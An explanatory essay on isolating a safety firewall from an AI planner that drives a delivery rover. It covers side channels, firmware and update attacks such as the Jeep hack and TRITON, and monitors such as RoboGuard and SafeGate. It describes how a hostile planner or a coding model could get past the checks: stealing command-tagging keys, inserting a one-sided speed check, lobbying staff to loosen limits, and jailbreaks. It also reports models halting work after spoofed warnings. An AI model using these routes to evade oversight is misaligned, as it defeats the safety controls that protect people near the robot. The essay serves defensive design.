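The list contains no Arm processors, which many robots use, but some Arm chips are vulnerable to other Spectre attacks.

Linux now clears the processor's record of past branches after a virtual machine has run and before QEMU takes over. Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300* reproduces the kernel developers' note that this most slows programs that switch often between the hypervisor and QEMU. The ETH Zurich researchers expect "minimal performance impact in common scenarios". Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, a second-hand report, puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. Where two programs can run on one core at the same time, the kernel documentation calls for an additional protection.

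The hypervisor Xen avoided the problem partly because of how its virtual machines communicate, according to an explanation by Olivier Lambert quoted in *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025). On Xen, a virtual machine leaves its requests in a buffer for another component to process later, so the two are less likely to run on the same core in quick succession. The rover gets a similar benefit if the firewall has its own core and reads the planner's proposals from a one-way buffer, because the planner then can't train the branch predictor on that core.

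A shared processor clock can carry information between the two sides even when they have separate cores, partitioned caches and no shared memory. A processor adjusts its clock speed to its workload, which can depend on the data it is handling. MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* reproduces an AMD notice about a side channel that exploits changes in processor frequency.

### Which secret is worth stealing?

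The key that the firewall uses to tag approved commands for the motors must be kept from the planner. If the planner is on the same bus as the motors and obtains that key, it can tag a command for 4 m/s itself, and the motor controllers will execute it. The rover's speed limit and the key for tagging proposals don't need the same protection, since the planner can find the limit by trial and error and its side already has the proposal key.

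The best defence is to wire the motors only to the firewall, so that no such key exists. If the builders need a secret key, they should use a cryptographic library whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on it, and replace the key from time to time.

### Hypervisor and firmware flaws

VMScape only lets an attacker read memory, but a flaw in the hypervisor itself can also let them change it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison, found the first published flaws of this class in two small hypervisors, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor. In Firecracker, the code that imitates a hardware device could write past the end of its memory, and a flaw in a companion tool could let an attacker overwrite files outside the virtual machine. Nobody has demonstrated a full takeover with either Firecracker flaw. According to the advisory for Cloud Hypervisor, the flaw there can lead to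 a complete escape from the virtual machine.

Firecracker had no published escape flaws until 2026, but that didn't prove it had none. A robot may well use a different hypervisor, but any hypervisor that imitates devices needs code to interpret requests from the virtual machine. Builders can reduce the risk of an escape by imitating as few devices as possible, running that code with few privileges and installing updates promptly.

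Some routes bypass the hypervisor. A device assigned to the wrong virtual machine, or one that the IOMMU doesn't confine, can overwrite the firewall's memory even if the hypervisor works correctly. Firmware on the chip can do the same. Many chips contain a small management processor that performs tasks for the other processors, such as encryption or switching parts of the chip on and off. It can often reach memory that the requester can't, so it has to check who made each request.

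AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware* explains that firmware on Zynq UltraScale+ chips didn't check whether the requesting processor had access to the memory address named in a request. A planner that could send such requests might therefore get the firmware to overwrite memory that the planner couldn't reach itself. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* describes the same kind of flaw in another family of chips.

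AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025) describes a related flaw in which the firmware did not check whether a request came from the chip's secure or non-secure side. Untrusted software might therefore have reached secure memory or switched off parts of the chip.

Nesti and colleagues built their pendulum and rover on chips of this family, though there is no sign that the flaws affected their systems. AMD released fixes for the Zynq chips in November 2025, but builders have to switch on the new address check, define which memory each processor may refer to, and configure the chip's memory-protection units, which are off by default. AMD also advises denying untrusted processors access to the channel that carries the requests.

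### Flipped bits and unstable power

Memory can change even when all the software is correct. Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge, and repeatedly opening the same rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. If the firewall's data lies next to the planner's, the planner may be able to flip a bit that it has no permission to write. One flipped bit can change a stored speed limit from 1,500 mm/s to 3,548 mm/s.

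Error-correcting memory repairs many such flips, and some memory chips refresh rows whose neighbours are accessed unusually often. Builders can also leave unused rows between the two sides' memory, or keep the limit in memory on the processor chip, which stores bits differently. Storing a second copy of the limit and comparing the two before each check catches most accidental changes.

Power and clock faults can make the firewall's processor give wrong results as well as reset. This can happen if a heavy load on the planner's side pulls the voltage too low for the clock speed. On some chips, software can also request voltages and clock speeds directly, so builders should deny the planner's virtual machine those controls. They should also give the firewall its own voltage regulator where possible and add a circuit that resets the firewall safely when the voltage drops.

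### What a separate microcontroller removes

Moving the firewall to a microcontroller removes most of these connections. The table assumes the microcontroller has its own memory and clock, and that the planner can reach it only by sending messages. The table's last column covers the seL4 kernel in a verified configuration.

| Influence | With a separate microcontroller | What the seL4 proofs cover |
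|---|---|---|
| **Cache and memory contention** | Removed | No time limit for the firewall's check |
| **Leaks through caches and speculation** | Removed, though the timing of replies can still leak | Not leaks through timing |
| **Hypervisor flaws** | Removed, because the firewall doesn't run on a hypervisor | The kernel's code, apart from start-up and assembly code |
| **Misassigned devices and management firmware** | Removed for the planner's chip | Assumed to be harmless |
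| **Memory disturbance** | Removed for the planner's memory | Assumed not to happen |
| **Power and clock faults** | Reduced, but both sides may use one battery | Assumed not to happen |

The verified configurations of seL4 run on a single core, so the planner and the firewall never compete for memory from two cores at once. The planner can still fill the caches with its data before the firewall runs, and a camera or graphics processor can keep using memory during the firewall's check.

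A safety island with its own memory, clock and power supply also avoids much of the contention. But if the chip's management firmware can write to the island's memory, a flaw like those in the Zynq chips could let the planner change the speed limit stored there.

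## Which routes go around the command interface?

If the rover's builders move the firewall to its own microcontroller and connect it to the planner with one cable, the command interface is the only channel between the two while the rover is driving. But people also have to load the firewall's program at the factory, set its limits, install its keys, diagnose its failures and replace its software to fix bugs. Each of these jobs needs its own route into the firewall, and most of these routes give more power than the command interface does. For example, an attacker who gets in through the update route can replace the program that would refuse a 4 m/s proposal sent through the command interface.

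| Route into the rover's firewall | Purpose | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmware update** | Replacing the firewall's program | A technician beside the rover, with a file that the builders' release team has signed |
| **Settings** | Changing the speed limit, the braking figures or the permitted area | Operations staff may tighten them remotely, but only a technician beside the rover may loosen them |
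| **Key installation** | Pairing the firewall with a new planner computer or motor controller | A technician beside the rover |
| **Service mode** | Turning the wheels during a repair | A technician beside the rover, at very low speed |
| **Debug port** | Reading and changing the chip's memory during development | Engineers, on development rovers only |
| **Boot program** | Checking and starting the firmware | Nobody, once the rover has left the factory |

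The planner isn't allowed to use any of these routes, but its computer may be connected to several of them. The rover's modem is probably attached to the planner's computer, because a firewall with its own internet connection would have a much larger attack surface. Update files for the firewall then pass through a computer that the builders don't trust. This is acceptable only if that computer can deliver a file but has no control over whether the firewall installs it.

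### The Jeep's second chip

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they took control of parts of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They started with the head unit, the dashboard computer that runs the radio and navigation. Anyone on the same phone network could reach its internal message service, which ran commands without requiring a password.

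The head unit's main chip could not send messages on the car's CAN buses, which connect the brakes, steering and engine. A separate low-power chip handled those messages and woke the main chip when necessary. On a diagram, this looks much like the rover's layout, with a small chip between an exposed computer and the actuators.

But the main chip also installed the small chip's updates, and the small chip accepted new firmware without checking for a signature. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks working out how the original firmware worked, then replaced it with a version that forwarded any message they chose. They did not need a flaw in the messages the two chips normally exchanged.

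Most of the car's other control units ignored diagnostic messages, the commands mechanics use for tests, once the car was moving faster than about 5 to 10 mph. The steering attack relied on these messages, so at first it worked only at low speed. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, says that further research gave the researchers control of steering and braking at speed.

A signature check on the small chip would have closed the update route. Miller writes that the check would have made the attack so much harder that he and Valasek would probably have stopped after compromising the head unit. A better-funded attacker, though, might have searched the small chip's firmware for another flaw. Miller also reports that another team reprogrammed an unprotected gateway chip in a Tesla Model S, and that Tesla then added code signing.

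Chrysler released a patch in July 2015 and recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Valasek and Miller did not study the patch closely, but they found that the head unit no longer accepted incoming connections. Blocking those connections protects drivers from this attack, but it wouldn't be enough for a safety firewall, because its designer has to assume that an attacker already controls the exposed computer.

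### TRITON and the engineering workstation

In 2017, attackers used malware now called TRITON to reprogram safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers, Triconex Tricons made by Schneider Electric, were dedicated devices for shutting the process down safely if it became dangerous, and they were separate from the computers that ran the plant. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

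The remaining route was the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write and load the safety controllers' programs. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security company FireEye, which found that the attackers had gained remote access to this workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a report from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that the programming protocol required no authentication. Engineers could restrict which network addresses the controllers would accept traffic from, but an attacker on the workstation would be using a permitted address.

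The controllers also had a physical defence, a key switch on the front panel. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) states that the malware could install itself only if this switch was in the "PROGRAM" position. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that, according to the security company Dragos, the switch was in that position during the attack and the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice. The plant could operate with the key in the wrong position because a Tricon accepts some program changes while running.

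Once loaded, the attackers' program used a flaw in the controller's firmware to gain full control and add hidden functions. According to CISA, the controller would then carry out the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back would not have stopped them.

The plant escaped worse harm partly because the attackers made mistakes. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the process down, and investigators then found the intrusion. The shutdown also depended on the controllers' fail-safe design, but better-written malware might not have triggered it.

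Turning the key to the run position and removing it, or keeping the attackers off the safety network, would have stopped this malware. Requiring signed programs might not have been enough by itself. Later Triconex controllers check signatures, but CISA points out that the signing certificates are on the engineering workstation, where an attacker could use them. The tags on the planner's commands have the same weakness, because an attacker who can use the key can produce valid tags.

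### Signed updates and secure boot

The rover's builders should therefore sign firmware on a computer that has no connection to the fleet, the planner or the technicians' laptops. The firewall stores only the public key, so a thief who takes a rover apart can't sign an update. The key shared by Unitree's robots lacked this protection. The signed file can travel through the modem, the planner's computer or a memory stick.

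When the file arrives, the firewall copies all of it into spare memory and checks the copy. The checking code must already be in the firewall. On the Jeep's head unit, that code came from the same USB stick as the update, so anyone who altered the update could also alter the check. The head unit also had the check-then-use error, on a scale of seconds instead of microseconds. It restarted between checking a stick and installing from it, and somebody could swap sticks during the restart.

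A valid signature doesn't rule out a downgrade, in which an attacker installs an old, genuine version with a known flaw. The builders signed that version themselves, so its signature is still correct. The firewall should also store the lowest version number it will accept, in a counter that can only go up:

install = signature valid AND version ≥ minimum version

The firewall should keep the old version in memory until the new one has started and passed its self-test, and only then raise the minimum version. If it raised the minimum before the new version had run, a faulty update could leave the rover with a new program that doesn't work and an old one that it refuses to start.

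Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the rover starts. A small boot program, made permanent by the manufacturer, checks the stored firmware before running it. If someone has altered the firmware, the boot program does not start it, so no approved commands reach the motor controllers and the rover stays parked. This protects against an attacker who bypasses the update process and writes directly to the firewall's storage.

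A boot check doesn't protect firmware that is already running. TRITON changed the controller's firmware only in working memory, so a boot check would have found nothing wrong with the stored copy. CISA notes that a full reset would have erased the changes. The rover's builders can make the memory that holds running code unwritable, where the microcontroller supports this. They can also restart the firewall every night while the rover is charging, so that an intruder whose changes exist only in working memory has to break in again each day.

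All of this depends on keeping the signing key secure. *Assuring Vehicle Update Integrity* (2020) proposes a split-key system for car firmware, built around existing relationships between carmakers and their main suppliers, partly to reduce the harm if a manufacturer's key leaks. A small robot company could get a similar benefit by requiring signatures from two people who keep their keys in different places.

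### A programming switch and a disabled debug port

The firewall should require both a signature and the press of a physical switch on the rover before it accepts an update. The signature shows who approved the update, and the switch shows that someone is standing beside the rover, which neither the planner nor an attacker can fake over a network. The switch is not enough by itself, because a technician may unknowingly bring an infected laptop, or a passer-by may reach the switch while the rover waits at a kerb.

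The plant in the TRITON case had a switch, but somebody left it on. To prevent this, the FBI has since recommended regular audits of the keys and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has advised removing and securing the key.

The rover's builders can have the switch cut power to the motors in programming mode, so that safety doesn't depend on technicians remembering to turn it back. A technician who forgets will find out at the start of the next delivery, when the rover won't drive. A chemical plant can't easily do this, because stopping the process for every small program change would be expensive, but cutting motor power to a parked rover interrupts nothing. The switch should also control write protection in hardware, so that the firewall's own software can't override it.

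Debug ports need stricter treatment because they often bypass every other check. An engineer with access to one can typically stop the processor, read its keys and change the speed limit in memory. Builders can permanently disable the port before a rover leaves the factory, although this makes failures harder to investigate. On some chips, opening the port first erases the keys and firmware, so a technician can still test the chip but can't tamper with a working firewall.

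Leftover debug access can also be reachable over a network. CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* describes an old debug account in the communication modules of some Tricon systems, the product line that TRITON attacked. The account was visible on the network, and the advisory gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0.

Service mode, which lets a technician turn the wheels during a repair, should run through the firewall with a separate, lower limit. A service connector wired directly to the motors would be another shared motor bus, and any software on the technician's laptop could command the motors through it.

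### Limits that only a visit can loosen

Operations staff sometimes need to change a limit quickly. If the pavements freeze, for example, they may want the whole fleet to slow to 0.8 m/s within minutes. If the firewall accepted no remote changes, the rovers would keep driving at 1.5 m/s on ice, but if it accepted any remote change, an attacker with the same access as the staff could raise the limit to 4 m/s.

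The firewall can solve this by storing two speed limits and applying the lower one:

speed limit = min(on-site limit, remote limit)

A technician sets the on-site limit to 1.5 m/s and can change it only while standing beside the rover with the programming switch on. Operations staff can lower the remote limit to 0.8 m/s for ice in the morning and raise it again in the afternoon, but no remote message can take the rover above 1.5 m/s. An attacker with remote access could still cancel the reduction for ice, or strand every rover by setting the remote limit to zero.

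Other settings affect safety just as much as the speed limit, even though they look like technical details. Suppose the firewall converts speeds into wheel rotations using a stored wheel diameter, and the real wheels measure 25 cm. If someone changes the stored value to 20 cm, the motors turn faster for the same command, and a rover that should be doing 1.5 m/s actually travels at

1.5 × 25 / 20 = 1.875 m/s

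while the stored speed limit remains at 1.5. The builders therefore have to work out, for each setting, which direction is stricter. For the wheel diameter it is upwards, and for the braking strength that the firewall assumes it is downwards. A new permitted area is stricter only if it lies completely inside the old one. Some settings, such as the angle at which the distance sensor is mounted, have no safe direction, so nobody should be able to change them remotely.

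Even a stricter limit can be dangerous at the wrong moment. A rover that receives a speed limit of zero halfway across a road would stop there. The firewall can wait to apply routine changes until the rover is stationary in a safe place, and reserve immediate stops for emergencies.

### When an AI system writes the firewall

The planner may also influence the firewall before either of them is installed. Programmers now use language models to write and review code, and the rover's builders might use the same model that later drives the rover. Signatures don't help, because the release team would sign the model's mistakes along with the rest of the code. Secure boot doesn't help either, because it only checks that the firmware is the version the team signed.

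The most likely problem is an accidental error. A model might write a one-sided speed check that misses negative numbers, then test it only with positive ones, so every test passes. The experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which GPT-5 put half of its fixes on the untrusted side of the boundary, is evidence that models can misunderstand what a firewall is for. A model could also write the same one-sided check on purpose, either because it followed a hostile instruction hidden in a document it read while coding or because it had learned to prefer fewer refusals. A reviewer who finds the error may be unable to tell which of these caused it.

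The best defence is a firewall small enough for someone who didn't write it to read closely. A second language model can help as an extra reader, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first, especially if both come from the same developer, so a person should give the final approval. People should also write the requirements themselves, in a form that a program can check, such as "no motor command is below 0 or above 1,500 mm/s". If a proof tool then confirms that the code meets the requirement, it matters much less who wrote the code, although a mistake in the requirement itself would still get through.

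Settings are harder to review than code because a wrong number looks just like a right one. If a reviewer accepts a model's incorrect proposal to raise the assumed braking strength from 1 to 2 m/s², the firewall's calculated stopping distance at full speed falls from 1.13 m to 0.56 m, and the rover brakes half a metre too late. The reviewer needs a measurement from someone who has tested the brakes, not the same model's summary of the test data. The planner might also push people to loosen the limits without touching any file, for example by repeatedly blaming the firewall for late parcels in delivery reports.

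Even a perfect review covers only the source code, but the microcontroller runs a compiled file, so a tampered build computer could add code that no reviewer sees. Reproducible builds address this by removing everything that varies between compilations, such as timestamps and folder names, so that the same source code and compiler always produce exactly the same file. Two people then compile the firmware on separately maintained computers and sign it only if their files are identical.

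A match is weaker evidence if both computers use the same tampered compiler, since both files would contain the same addition. The builders can reduce this risk by getting their compilers from independent sources and checking them against each other. Coding assistants should have no access to the signing keys and no permission to change the build computers, because the model could otherwise approve its own work.

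### Does a locked firewall keep its flaws longer?

Every restriction on updates also slows repairs, and the Tricon's history suggests that this is a serious drawback. Schneider Electric released a version that fixed the flaw behind TRITON in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that vulnerable older versions were still in use. A fix for the debug account had existed since February 2012, eight years before CISA's advisory. Plants replace safety equipment slowly for many reasons, including the cost of shutting down, so these delays don't all come from security restrictions. But a firewall that needs a site visit for every update will keep some flaws longer than one that updates itself.

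Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 rovers would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks for one technician working full time. An automatic remote update might take an hour, but an attacker who stole the signing keys could use the same system to install a malicious firewall on all the rovers just as quickly.

The builders can have most of the speed without that risk. The firewall can receive the signed file remotely and store it in spare memory until someone turns the programming switch. If the rovers return to a depot every night to charge, a worker who spends a minute on each can update the whole fleet in about 17 working hours, and several workers can do it in one night. If a flaw is too dangerous to leave until then, operations staff can keep the rovers parked by setting the remote speed limit to zero, provided the flaw doesn't affect the limit itself.

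This works less well for machines that technicians can rarely reach, such as sensors at sea or privately owned cars. Their builders may reasonably accept remote updates for the firewall, with two signatures, downgrade protection and a trial on a few machines first. The boot program should also record and report every update. Miller recalls attacking the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogramming its control units tens of times, and the car never reported a problem to Chrysler.

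## What harm can valid commands still do?

Suppose the rover's builders have solved every problem so far. The firewall runs on its own chip, no route bypasses it, and every command that reaches it is genuine, well formed and within its permitted range. The rover can still cause harm in four ways:

- A command can be safe in one place and dangerous in another, such as 1.2 m/s along an open pavement and 1.2 m/s towards a kerb.
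- A series of commands can do damage that no single command in it would do.
- A sensible command can arrive after the situation has changed.
- The firewall can refuse a command that the rover needed to finish its work or get out of the way.

Signed missions deal with a fifth case, a physically safe errand that nobody authorised.

### How far the rover travels before it stops

The cost of lateness is easy to calculate. Suppose something appears in front of the rover. For a delay t the rover carries on at its speed v and covers a distance v·t. Then it brakes with deceleration a. Its speed falls steadily to zero over a time v/a, so its average speed while braking is v/2 and the braking distance is v/2 × v/a. The total is

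d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The calculations so far assumed weak brakes, with a deceleration of 1 m/s². Suppose that on dry pavement the rover manages 1.5 m/s². From its top speed of 1.5 m/s, it then needs:

| Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.15 m | 0.75 m | 0.90 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |

If the planner freezes just after the firewall has approved 1.5 m/s, the watchdog's timeout determines how long braking is delayed. If the brakes respond at once, the total stopping distance is 0.90 m with a 0.1 s timeout and 1.50 m with a 0.5 s timeout.

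An old distance reading does the same damage as a slow watchdog. If the reading is half a second old, a rover at full speed is 0.75 m closer to the wall than the firewall calculates. The firewall should therefore record when each reading arrived and add the reading's age to t.

The time field in the planner's message shows when the planner sent the command, not when the camera took the picture behind it, so it doesn't solve this problem. A planner that needs two seconds to interpret a picture can put the current time on a command that was right when the machine was three metres back. The firewall can catch this only with a fresh reading of its own.

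Builders who are stuck with a slow sensor can lower the speed instead. Solving the formula for v gives

v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With 0.90 m of clear pavement and a delay of 0.5 s, the highest safe speed is about 1.06 m/s.

The analysis so far assumes that the obstacle is a wall, which doesn't move. The rover takes 1.1 s to stop from full speed, including a 0.1 s delay. In that time it travels 0.9 m, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.65 m. To stop before they meet, the rover has to start reacting when the person is 2.55 m away.

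### The firewall needs its own distance sensor

The firewall approves a speed if the measured distance D is large enough:

D ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

If the planner supplies D as well as v, it controls both sides of this comparison and can get its own commands approved by reporting enough clear pavement. A valid tag on the report wouldn't prevent this. The sensor has to be wired to the firewall, and the firewall should treat a missing reading as a distance of zero.

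The planner's camera can still be useful, since it may detect a glass door or a flight of steps that a simple distance sensor misses. The firewall can accept the planner's estimate safely if it always uses the smaller number:

D = min(firewall's reading, planner's estimate)

A planner that lies about the distance can then slow the rover down but can never speed it up.

### Synergistic Simplex and a hostile planner

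*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety monitor can go further and use machine-learning outputs to relax its checks under certain conditions. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars. In that design, the monitor finds obstacles with LiDAR and a geometric method whose detection limits engineers can calculate, and it stops the car if the neural network has missed one. But the monitor doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may stop for a car parked in the next lane.

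Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the lane markings detected by the neural network. The monitor brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

To decide which outputs the monitor may use, Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a diagram, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function could spread to another. The monitor may use an output only if no chain of arrows connects its source with the obstacle detector in either direction. A fault upstream of the detector could mislead both the detector and its monitor, and using an output from downstream would create a feedback loop that their analysis doesn't cover. Lane detection passes this test, and the monitor then prevents a collision when the obstacle detector fails, as long as lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues compare this assumption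 with the usual one that the brakes work.

In simulation, the unprotected network hit an undetected obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, while Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex never hit it. Synergistic Simplex was much more useful when the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, finishing the route in seven runs out of ten, compared with one for Perception Simplex. The tests assumed working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles, and the LiDAR took only two measurements a second.

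A hostile planner breaks the assumption about lanes, because it controls both outputs. It can leave out a pedestrian and also move the lane markings so that the pedestrian appears to be outside the lane. The paper's own formulas show the effect. Let f₁ be the probability that faulty lane detection leads to an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that an unmonitored obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that faulty lane data misleads the monitor. If both functions fail, the probability of an accident is:

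| Design | Probability |
|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

An attacker tries to make f₂ and f₃ equal to 1. If this succeeds, the first and last rows both equal 1, so the monitor in Synergistic Simplex gives no protection, while the risk with Perception Simplex stays at f₁.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover a double failure, and they call the added risk marginal. That judgment is reasonable for accidental faults if both functions rarely fail together. But two functions with no arrow between them can still share a cause of failure, such as an intruder on the computer that runs both. In the simulation, the lane markings and the obstacle detections came from the same neural network. The conditions are therefore suitable for a faulty planner but not for a hostile one. A rover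 could still use lane data if a separate detector on the firewall's side produced it, but that detector would join the trusted computing base.

The other half of the design, which handles rejected commands, works better. When the monitor rejects a command, it reports which limit the command broke, and the planner can try again. The monitor checks the second proposal as strictly as the first, so a hostile planner gains no advantage by sending false information. In a separate simulation, retrying this way let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. But the published algorithm sets no deadline for the second proposal, and the rover travels another 15 cm for every tenth of a second that the firewall waits. The rover's builders would have to include that wait in t.

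### Drone commands that pass every check

The rover has one command with two numbers, so its builders can work through most of the ways a valid command might be dangerous. But the MAVLink drone protocol has more than 300 commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who damage a drone with commands that the protocol allows. The attacker has taken over some of the drone's software, such as the network drivers, and controls the ground station, so every message is properly authenticated.

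In the first of the three cases they describe, several settings are each within their permitted range but dangerous together. Earlier researchers had crashed a drone by setting its maximum pitch rate (the limit on how fast the nose can tip) barely above the default while two related settings were high. The PX4 autopilot accepts values up to eight times the default.

The second case is a command sent at the wrong moment. According to the documentation for ArduPilot, another autopilot, a drone should release its parachute only if it isn't climbing and is above a minimum height, among other conditions. The software didn't enforce these conditions, and researchers opened the parachute during a climb.

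The third case depends on the order of messages. A ground station announces how many waypoints it will send and then sends them. In a real incident with no attacker, a pilot resent some waypoints, got errors and uploaded a second mission. The drone began the second mission but then behaved as if it were flying the first, because it had stored waypoints the pilot thought it had discarded.

The defence combines isolation with a monitor called DATUM. The seL4 kernel keeps the network software and the flight software in separate virtual machines, and DATUM checks each message before it reaches the flight software. DATUM's rules can refer to other settings, the drone's current state and earlier messages, which covers the three cases.

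DATUM detected all three attacks. This was a fairly weak test, because the researchers had written rules for these attacks and sent the messages straight to the monitor, in simulation. The monitor added only about 0.25 milliseconds of delay and used 14 MB of memory. Isolation added more delay, raising the average with PX4 from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, mainly because of how the two virtual machines exchanged data.

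Writing correct rules is harder than running them. For example, Amorim and colleagues give a formula that limits the maximum pitch rate to a weighted product of three other settings. One of the three is zero by default, so on a drone with default settings the formula as printed would rule out every positive value. The limit also rises with the settings that made the crash possible, when it should fall.

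The rover's firewall needs rules of the same kinds. The rover's sideways acceleration in a turn is its speed multiplied by its turn rate. The firewall permits a speed of 1.5 m/s and a turn rate of 1 radian per second, which together give 1.5 m/s². If a tall parcel makes the rover unsteady above 1 m/s², the firewall has to limit the product as well as the speed and turn rate. Quick swings from left to right could tip the rover over even below that limit. To prevent them, the firewall has to store the last turn rate it approved and restrict how much the next one may differ.

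Rules like these can't prevent every harm. The planner could follow a frightened person down the street at walking pace, two metres behind, without breaking any limit on speed, turning or distance.

### Checking what a command means

To reject that, a checker needs information about what the robot is doing and to whom. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which was built for this purpose. The designer writes general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model, which the robot's user can't prompt, combines these rules with a map of the surroundings to produce precise constraints, such as not entering the area where a person is standing. A conventional program then checks the planner's proposed plan against the constraints and rejects the plan if it breaks any of them.

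The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including colliding with a person and blocking an emergency exit. GPT-4o was both planner and checker. The strongest ready-made jailbreak got the planner to produce a harmful plan in 92.3% of simulated trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3% while still allowing all the safe tasks. On a physical wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests.

An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of trials. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. A correct speed limit, by contrast, blocks every command that exceeds it, no matter how many times the attacker tries.

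Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's conventional program always enforces the constraints it receives, so failures occur when the language model writes the wrong constraints. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. They also concede that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. If the mapping software runs on the planner's computer, an attacker there can remove a person from the map so that RoboGuard no longer protects them.

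*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which examines the user's request before the robot plans anything. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the robot's information about the user. The software matches each hazard to a human-written template, and fixed rules then determine whether to accept the task, reject it or ask a question. An accepted task comes with a contract, a list of conditions that the software checks against the plan and again before and after each action.

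On 230 tasks the team put together, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. RoboGuard accepted 74.7% of the safe tasks and 39.0% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt also accepted no unsafe tasks, but accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones, mostly because it kept asking for clarification.

RoboGuard's 39.0% is consistent with its much better results in its own tests, because the two sets of tests measure different things. RoboGuard's tests used openly harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. Many of SafeGate's hazards arise from missing information, a combination of harmless things or what the robot leaves behind. One request was to bring a bottle with unspecified contents from the fridge to a person in the bedroom. SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated tasks with hazards like these, while RoboGuard allowed 28.

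SafeGate had some advantages in this comparison, since its developers wrote both the first templates and the benchmark. The reported tests also didn't include jailbreaks. RoboGuard's model never receives the user's request, but SafeGate's language model receives it directly, so an attacker could try to word a request to mislead the hazard analysis.

| | Fixed physical limits | RoboGuard | SafeGate |
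|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks** | Speed, turning and stopping distance | Whether a plan breaks a general rule in these surroundings | Whether a task could create a hazard, now or later |
| **Misses** | Harm that breaks no physical limit | People and objects missing from the map, and constraints the model gets wrong | Hazards the model overlooks |
| **Adds to the trusted computing base** | A distance sensor and its wiring | A language model, the mapping software with its cameras, and the logic tools | A language model, the description of the scene and user, the templates, the plan checker and the monitor's sensors |

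The rover's builders can use a language model to check the meaning of errands without relying on it to enforce the speed limit. If the model can only refuse errands, and the firewall still examines every resulting command, a mistake by the model can't make the rover drive faster than 1.5 m/s. The model belongs to the trusted computing base only for guarantees that depend on meaning, such as never following people. It also has time for this check because it judges one errand or plan rather than 100 commands a second.

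### False warnings that stop the robot

A planner can also cause trouble by stopping too readily. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested what happens when a robot's microphone picks up a short, false safety warning. The attacker doesn't ask for anything harmful. The warning sounds genuine, so the language model responds as it should in a real emergency.

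They simulated a household robot with four models. With an ordinary prompt and the five most effective warnings, the models stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials:

| Model | Trials in which the robot stopped |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% |

Repeating a warning didn't reliably make it more effective, but combining different warnings did. In another set of tests, three different warnings stopped the robot in 79% to 98% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 38% to 74% for a single warning. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. A careful engineer would too, but in this attack the warnings aren't independent because they all come from the same attacker.

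They then tried six defensive prompts. Telling the models to distrust everything they heard cut the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%. But all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL also found another way to waste time. It stopped in only 10% of trials but spent another 88% acknowledging the warning instead of working. (It did this fairly often without any warning as well, so the attack caused only part of the disruption.)

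These tests examined decisions in a simulation, not the behaviour of physical robots, and covered only defences written into prompts. Steinberg and Gal recommend changing the design instead, for example by verifying a speaker's voice before the text reaches the model.

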